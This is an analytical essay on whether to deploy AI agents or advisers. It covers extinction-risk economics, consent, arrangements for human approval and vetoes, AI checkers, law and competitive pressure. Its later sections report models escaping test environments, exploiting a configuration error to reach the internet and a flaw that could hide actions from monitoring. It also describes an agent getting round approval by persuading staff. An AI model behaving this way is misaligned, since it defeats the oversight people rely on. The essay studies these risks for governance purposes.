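Years of life are only part of what people hope to get from AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, an economic analysis of growth and extinction, Jones (2023) asks how much risk people should accept to become richer. In his first example, using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. People in this example should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

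As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Economists describe how quickly this happens with a number, γ. Jones's model first assumes that using the AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year. If γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have taken a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they should never start, with either value of γ. Jones says he made up both yearly risk figures.

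In his second model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the AI. Growth then rises from 2 to 10 per cent a year, and the AI may also halve the death rate. The table gives the highest acceptable risk.

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1 per cent, because the benefit of consumption has a limit. The benefit of living longer has no such limit. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that a planner with a realistic dislike of risk may prefer not to develop transformative AI if the danger cannot be removed, and that only unlimited benefits from consumption reverse this result.

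Like Bostrom, Jones compares using AI with going without it. Adapting his formula, again, to include a riskless adviser greatly changes the tolerable risk from the agent. Suppose γ is 2, and growth is 10 per cent with the agent and 8 per cent with the adviser. If neither system affects the death rate, including the adviser lowers the tolerable risk from 4.9 to 0.5 per cent. If both halve the death rate, the tolerable risk is 0.4 per cent, but if only the agent can halve it, the tolerable risk is about 26 per cent. Whether people should accept a serious risk for an agent therefore depends much more on whether medical progress requires one than on how quickly it would make them rich.

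Jones also finds that caring more about the distant future can make people accept more risk, which seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. If AI halves the death rate, reducing the discount rate raises the extinction risk people would accept in exchange for infinite consumption from about 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would also live longer. This result depends on people having only one chance to get the better medicine. If they could get it ten years later from an adviser, all but the first few generations would live just as long, and concern for the future would again favour safety.

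Such models are easy to get wrong. *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's work to decisions about pausing. Nine months later, Houlden corrected a coding error and found that a pause was best in some cases after all.

A simpler calculation prices the risk without counting future generations. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year. By this standard, an agent that adds one percentage point of extinction risk has to bring each American over $100,000 more in benefits than an adviser would. If it adds a tenth of a point, it has to bring $10,000 more, which is easier to imagine.

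Jones argues from the figures that spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year on reducing the risk would be worthwhile in most of the cases he considers. Some of that money could pay for more reviewers and faster laboratories, which would also reduce the benefits lost to delay.

### Consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole approach. He says that Bostrom chose to leave out future generations, and that promising to deal with them in later work is not good enough when policymakers may act on Bostrom's paper first. He also argues that the calculation ignores what people want. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Many care about their grandchildren's grandchildren, who do not appear in the model.

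Bostrom discusses concern for other people, but only for those now alive. He expects the effects to roughly cancel out, since young and old care about each other. He also writes that his analysis supports no particular policy. That is a fair defence against the charge that he recommends a 97 per cent risk, but a weaker one against the charge that he left out most of what people value.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, however good the odds. A patient's refusal mainly affects that patient, but one person's refusal to allow the launch of a superintelligence would have to apply to everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Like most laws, this would impose a decision on a minority who disagreed, but ordinary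 laws don't risk killing that whole minority.

The objection also applies to delay, because a patient who dies waiting for a treatment did not agree to wait. But governments have long let regulators delay new drugs without asking every patient, and hardly anyone thinks a company should be allowed to risk the lives of strangers because its product might cure them.

Human review does not satisfy Häggström either, because a duty officer who signs a quarantine order consents only for herself. She can at least refuse on behalf of the people in the district, and they can vote out the officials who appointed her. Neither is possible when software closes the district by itself under a rule the residents have not been told about.

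### How little anyone knows about the risk

All of these calculations need an estimate of the risk, and nobody has a good one. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Bostrom starts his model of safety testing by assigning equal probability to seven possible levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent. Even a reliable estimate of the risk from AI in general would not settle the choice between an agent and an adviser, which depends on the difference between p_A and p_O.

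Plausible estimates of the risk could easily favour either the agent or the adviser. With V at 10,000, the tolerable extra risk in the earlier example was about 1 in 1,000. Two sets of guesses about the four premises behind p_A gave risks of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 400. If advising removed that risk entirely, the first set would favour the agent and the second the adviser.

People who are unsure of the extra risk should average the values they think possible, weighted by how likely each is. If someone thinks the extra risk is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1 percentage point, the average is about 0.5 points. That is five times the tolerable amount, even though there is an even chance that the agent is safe enough. High estimates therefore influence the decision more than low ones. Sceptics reasonably object that anybody could then block a technology by inventing a frightening number, so high estimates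 should be backed by reasons. Agents have already broken into other organisations' computers, which is a reason to take some risk seriously but gives little guidance on whether the risk of extinction is 1 per cent or a thousandth of that.

Starting with advice may let people learn more before they commit themselves. If V is 100, B_A is 30, B_O is 20, p_O is 1 per cent, and p_A is equally likely to be 2 or 20 per cent, then using the agent now is worth 0.89 × 130, or 115.7, and using the adviser is worth 118.8. If people could first learn which value of p_A is right, they would use the agent in the safer case, for 127.4, and the adviser in the other, for 118.8. The average is 123.1, which is 4.3 more than using the adviser without that information, so people should be willing to give up as much as 4.3 in benefits while they wait for it.

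The decision then depends on whether people can estimate p_A, the risk that the agent causes a catastrophe. Researchers can study how an adviser reasons, test it on invented emergencies and compare its plans with what later happens. They may well be able to distinguish a system with a 20 per cent risk from one with a 2 per cent risk this way. They are much less likely to distinguish 0.2 per cent from 0.02 per cent, and a system capable enough to be dangerous might recognise the tests. Letting the agent act for a while would provide more information, but if p_A is high, the agent might cause a catastrophe before people find out.

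## Limited authority to act, and the pressure to widen it

An operator who wants to learn how an agent behaves can let it do some things alone and make it ask about the rest. Several ways of dividing a decision between software and people fall between an oracle that only displays text and an agent that acts without restriction. They differ in how long the software waits, and even more in what happens when the person who should be checking doesn't answer.

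### Four ways to divide a decision

With *approval before each action*, the system proposes an action and waits for a person to agree. With a *veto window*, it announces an action and takes it after a fixed time unless somebody objects. With *advance authority*, people name a class of actions they can easily undo, and the system takes those without asking. With *review afterwards*, the system acts and keeps a record that people read later.

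| Arrangement | Speed it recovers | Irreversible errors it still admits | If the reviewer is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | None | Those she approves by mistake, and harm caused by waiting | Nothing happens |
| Veto window | Everything beyond the length of the window | Those nobody spots in time | The action goes ahead |
| Advance authority | All of it, inside the class | Actions that people wrongly put in the class, and small steps that add up | Inside the class, the action goes ahead |
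| Review afterwards | All of it | Any that the system makes | The action stands |

Human approval is the usual safeguard for decisions that are too important to get wrong. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a large, irreversible payment. They worry that a user facing many requests will approve them without proper review, and ask whether a minimum review time would help. It might prevent careless approvals, but it would also lengthen every wait. They also point out that an agent may reach a forbidden result through a permitted action. If it needs approval to transfer money but not to send email, it can email someone in the accounts department and persuade them to make the transfer.

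A veto window limits the delay, but it protects people only if somebody looks in time. If s is the share of proposals that a reviewer gets to before the window closes, and c is her catch rate, then

share of harmful actions that get through = 1 − s × c

If a system must wait for a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the harmful proposals she reviews, 10 per cent get through. If the system can instead act once a review window closes, and she reaches only 80 per cent of harmful proposals in time, 28 per cent get through. A longer window lets her review more of them in time but loses some of the speed that the window was meant to recover.

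Authorizing a class of actions in advance recovers the most speed for the least risk, provided that people choose the class well. That is hard because whether an action is reversible depends on who has to reverse it, how soon, and how many other actions have to be reversed with it. A company can easily reconnect one laptop, but if the software disconnects every laptop on a Monday morning, the company may lose a day's business. The authority should therefore limit how many actions the system may take and for how long. Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents could "time out" until a person renews their permission, so that the system eventually stops if nobody responds.

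Classes of permitted actions also tend to grow. After a month without trouble, somebody will propose adding another kind of action, and the record will contain no evidence against it. Many users of Anthropic's coding agent widened its authority much faster, by writing standing rules that allowed almost any command.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is the lightest form of oversight, and Shavit and colleagues recommend it only for actions that are easier to reverse than those needing approval. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which she notices too late to get a refund. A daily review might have caught the purchase before the refund deadline and saved her the money, but a weekly one would have been too late. People who rely on later review have to know the deadline for undoing each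 kind of action and check the record before it passes.

### Isolating a hospital's computers

Suppose a hospital has 1,600 office computers and 400 on its wards, where nurses read test results, drug orders and alarms. At 2 a.m. its security software detects what looks like ransomware, a program that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment. It seems to have infected two office computers and two on the wards. The software can stop an infection by cutting every computer in a section off from the network. If the alarm is real and nobody does this, the number of infected computers doubles every ten minutes, so after t minutes it is

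4 × 2^(t/10)

The night manager usually checks an alarm and answers within 20 minutes, but when she is dealing with another emergency, she answers after 90 minutes. The veto window in this example is 20 minutes. The advance authority covers only the offices, so action in the wards still needs her approval.

| Arrangement | Computers infected, ordinary night | Computers infected, bad night | Wards cut off by a false alarm, bad night |
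|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 16 | All 2,000 | Not at all |
| Veto window | 16 | 16 | 70 minutes |
| Advance authority for the offices | 10 | 402 | Not at all |
| Review afterwards | 4 | 4 | 90 minutes |

On an ordinary night, approval and the veto window give the same result, because the manager answers before the window closes. If she doesn't answer, requiring approval lets the attack spread through the whole hospital. A hospital choosing between the two is therefore deciding whether the AI should act when it gets no answer, which is most likely at night or at weekends, when criminals often attack.

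The better choice depends on how many alarms are real. Suppose a full infection would put the wards' computers out of use for ten days, while a timely isolation puts them out of use for one day as staff clean them. Isolation then saves nine days, or 12,960 minutes, if the alarm is real, and wastes 70 minutes if it is false. If q is the share of alarms that are real, going ahead in silence loses less time when

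12,960 × q > 70 × (1 − q)

This is true whenever q is above about 0.5 per cent. By this calculation, the hospital should let the software act even if 99 alarms in 100 are false.

Minutes are a crude measure, though. During those 70 minutes, a nurse who can't see that a patient is allergic to penicillin may give it to him. An engineer can restore the computers' connection in seconds, but the harm to the patient may be irreversible. Criminals who learn the rule could also set off false alarms to make the hospital disconnect its own wards.

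The hospital could let the software isolate the office computers at once and the ward computers after a 20-minute window. Ten computers would then be infected on either kind of night. Even if nobody vetoed the isolation, the window would give nurses time to print the drug charts and telephone the laboratory before the wards lost their connection. A person should still decide whether to isolate any equipment that a patient needs to survive the next hour.

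The cheapest improvement may be to add a second manager. An alarm would then be less likely to go unanswered, although a major accident could still occupy both managers at once.

### Whether an AI can do the vetting

A reviewer that answered in two seconds would remove most of the conflict. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Yoshua Bengio argues that this reviewer need not be another agent, because blocking a bad action only requires predicting how likely it is to cause harm. This is the first use LawZero intends for Scientist AI, whose predictor estimates what is true and gains nothing from the outcome. In the hospital, the agent would propose isolating the wards, and the predictor would estimate the chance that doing so would harm a patient.

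Sceptics can say that this only moves the problem, since people who could not judge the agent must now judge the predictor. Shavit and colleagues describe a recursive issue, in which an input that makes an agent malfunction may also affect the system that checks it. For example, a criminal could hide an instruction in a file that both of them read, and the checker would then fail to report the attack. Using a second copy of the same model as the checker could also double the bill, while a smaller model costs less but may miss what a more capable agent is doing. Companies that compete on price will be tempted to check less.

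But the predictor is easier to trust than the agent because its job is narrower. Shavit and colleagues note that recognising a bad plan is often easier than devising a good one. A hospital could also test the predictor on thousands of past alarms in an afternoon, which it cannot do with the night manager. And a harmful action would then require both systems to fail instead of one, which is a large improvement if they tend to fail on different cases.

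The improvement is smaller if the agent can keep trying. Suppose the predictor wrongly clears one harmful proposal in 1,000. If the agent revises its harmful plan after each refusal, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through in 1,000 attempts is 63 per cent. A predictor's miss rate is therefore of little use for judging safety without knowing how many attempts the agent gets.

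Bengio wants to go further and turn the predictor into an agent. It would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and software would use those estimates to choose an action. He believes that the mathematical guarantees would carry over. But the same system would then propose and check actions, so a blind spot that made a harmful action look attractive would also make it look safe. Bengio could answer that an honest predictor needs no separate checker, but the strength of that answer depends on the evidence that the predictor is honest. Wiblin also reports that some critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice, or ready in time.

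A good predictor would reduce how much people have to take on trust. They would still have to decide how much predicted risk to one patient is acceptable to save the hospital's network, because no forecast of the consequences can settle that.

### What law and policy require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article does not generally require approval before each action, so any of the four arrangements might comply if it suited the risk. The rule is stricter for software that identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can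 waive this for police and border authorities.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes an amending law that took effect in July 2026 and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Even then, Article 14 may not apply to the hospital's security software because, according to the Act's recitals, components used only for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. The Act does not cover military systems.

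The main text governing autonomy in American weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in WTOP News, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). It doesn't require a person to approve every shot, though people often think it does. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and it permits such weapons. Senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use. A commander may exercise enough judgement by deciding when and where to activate one, which amounts to authorizing irreversible actions in advance.

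In June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated directive to account for AI's growing abilities. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that officials approved a revised targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a person initiates them now. According to the doctrine, the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require completely autonomous systems, which would raise serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

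Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that people may be unable to keep up even with checking AI targeting. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes an attempt by legislators to set their own rules, but a panel's approval does not make law. There is also no agreement on what the rules should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions, but acknowledges that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

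Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement isn't legally binding and provides no way to check compliance. It also doesn't cover the warnings that inform the decision. Stanislav Petrov had complete control over what he reported in 1983, and the danger came from the false satellite warning he received. In 2026 the United States and China took steps towards a hotline for AI incidents, which could help if a system on either side did something its operators had not intended.

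### Why advisers may not stay advisers

These rules leave operators much freedom to widen what a system does on its own, and Gwern's economic argument implies that they will use it. An agent does more for its user than an adviser, so users of advisers either lose business to users of agents or switch to agents themselves to survive. Advisers therefore fall out of use unless a rule restrains everyone.

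Military planners feel this pressure most strongly. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, quoted in a forum discussion of oracles, lists reasons for governments to reduce human control over drones. Remote piloting requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Air combat is already near the limit of human reaction times. Operators are expensive, and the monotony of their work leads to accidents. A drone submarine is the extreme case because it must keep radio silence before and during combat, so it cannot ask an operator for instructions.

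The pressure to widen an AI's authority may increase in business as AI improves. Genewein and colleagues expect tasks that still need people to become economic bottlenecks, which would attract further automation. Amdahl's law implies the same for human review, which takes up a growing share of the total time as the other steps speed up.

Bengio compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose two companies each decide whether to keep their human reviewers. The table shows one company's profit.

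| | Rival keeps reviewers | Rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps reviewers | 10 | 4 |
| Company drops them | 14 | 7 |

Whatever the rival does, dropping the reviewers pays better, by 4 in one case and 3 in the other. If both reason this way, each earns 7 when it could have earned 10, because neither gains on the other and both have more accidents. A fine can change this. If inspectors detect a violation with probability v and the fine is F, a company has no reason to drop its reviewers when

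v × F > 4

The argument is weakest where it assumes that agents are better for their users. In the simulated cyberattacks described earlier, the automatic rule was three times as fast as human review but contained about half as many attacks. A company that learns this will keep its analysts even without the threat of a fine. Customers may also prefer a careful supplier. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes how it works in recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says that those companies soon become more interested in the practice.

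Amodei accepts that there is also a commercial race to the bottom, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi draws a harsher conclusion in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that a company that races to build superintelligence so that it can lead on safety makes others race too, and that spreading its safety practices does little to make up for this if those practices are inadequate.

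### The 2019 defence of oracle research

In 2019 a forum contributor who signs as Steve argued that Gwern's argument leads to the wrong conclusion. He assumed that researchers can build an oracle that is capable, honest and not manipulative, and considered only whether it would be worth having if agents can outcompete it. Steve marked the post as low-confidence, and in 2022 he added that it had errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

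His first reply is *bootstrapping*. If the oracle is not powerful enough, people can ask it how to build a better one and make the changes themselves. They can also ask it how to design a safe agent. One commenter objected that an oracle able to answer such questions would already be very powerful, so the hard part would be over. That counts more for oracles than against them. The main difficulty is that people would have to check a design that was beyond their own abilities, and any dishonesty in the first system could pass into the second. Bengio calls using untrusted AI to design the next generation "the most crazy, dangerous bet". Bootstrapping is therefore attractive only to people who have already solved the problem of honesty. It also partly supports Gwern's position, because an oracle that helps people build a safe agent is not the final product.

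Steve's second reply is that nobody can avoid the coordination problem. However capable a safe design is, some less safe design will be more capable, and somebody will be tempted to build it. At some point people have to agree to stop, and he thinks they might as well stop at oracles, which could already speed up research and improve decisions. He seems right that the coordination problem is unavoidable, since most restrictions reduce performance and so need enforcement.

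Steve gives two reasons why the oracle stage is the easiest place to stop. One is a technical barrier. A rogue employee could probably delete the part of an agent that asks for permission, but turning an oracle into an agent would take more work. He was unsure how high this barrier would be. For present systems it is low, because a short program that prompts a model for the next step and carries it out can turn an oracle into an agent.

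His other, stronger reason is that a rule that advanced AI may do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen" is simple, and outside inspectors have some chance of verifying compliance. Requiring agents to have a low impact would lead to endless disputes about what counts as low. In the earlier formula, a clear rule raises v, so a smaller fine is enough.

But a stricter rule also increases the temptation to break it. Suppose a company gains 4 by secretly using agents where the law allows only oracles, and inspectors detect this 80 per cent of the time. To deter this, the fine must be above 4/0.8, or 5. If the law instead allows agents but requires approval for irreversible actions, and breaking that rule gains the company 1 but is detected 20 per cent of the time, the fine must again be above 5. Steve's argument succeeds if the ban's clarity raises the detection rate by a larger factor than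 the ban raises the profit from violations, but it fails if the benefits lost to the ban are large enough.

Commenters raised two further problems with the bright line. The person reading the screen may come to follow the AI's advice out of habit or to avoid blame. And since experts have no agreed test for when ordinary software becomes advanced AI, every company would insist that its own system was still ordinary software. Steve wanted to exempt narrow robots and automated systems, but admitted that he didn't know where to draw that line.

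### The move to agents and the pauses of 2026

Most of what AI companies have done since 2019 is consistent with Gwern's view. They turned question-answering models into agents that write and run code, and let users skip the approvals. Even LawZero, which began with a design that would only answer questions, is now working on an agent. Bengio told Wiblin that the world is demanding and building agents. He also said that leading companies are so absorbed in keeping up with each other that they focus on small changes to the current approach.

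Customers can punish a supplier that sets limits. Anthropic wanted a contractual assurance that the American military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons. WTOP News reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on being able to use them for anything the Pentagon considered lawful and sought to label the company a supply-chain risk, and that Trump tried to stop every federal agency from using its chatbot. Anthropic sued. The dispute shows that the pressure to remove limits can be strong, and that a company can resist it, at least for a while.

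OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the best evidence on the other side. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused its frontier training in August and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and all tool use for its most capable models, which for a short time removed much of what made them agents.

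The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October, resuming training and internal use. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired these flaws, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company barred internet access when it resumed, so it went back to using agents but gave them fewer ways to act than before.

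Gwern's argument, in its strongest form, implies that no company can stop alone without serious loss. OpenAI did stop, and on 17 November it was releasing new models again. But eleven days is too short a time to lose many customers, so the episode is a weak test of the argument. OpenAI also decided for itself when the danger was over. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found several weaknesses, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

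The episode is also a problem for the 2019 defence. "No internet access" is about as clear a rule as "only pixels on a screen", yet one configuration error broke it. A clear rule makes violations easier to recognise when somebody checks for them. However, outsiders did find weaknesses once OpenAI gave them access, which suggests that v in the formula depends as much on inspectors' access as on the wording of the rule.

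Anthropic has since chosen a longer delay. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company put off the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen security and alignment. Lotz (2026) also reported the delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei says that no incident prompted it. If that is true, the delay is better evidence against Gwern than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic gave up time without being forced to by an emergency. However, waiting may be easier when a company's main rival has recently done the same.

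Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) describes discussions at both companies about keeping future models inside the laboratory or halting the training of more advanced ones, but no general suspension. Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He proposes laws that would require outside evaluators with employee-level access and let regulators block training when safeguards fall behind. Such laws would raise the chance of detecting violations and the penalties for them, and would also bind rivals.

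One of Amodei's proposals is a veto window for AI development. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a new model before using it for research on the capabilities of the next, and he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait gives people time to find a fault before the model helps to build its successor. If the research can start after the wait even when nobody has checked the model, the company has the same problem as the hospital with an absent night manager.
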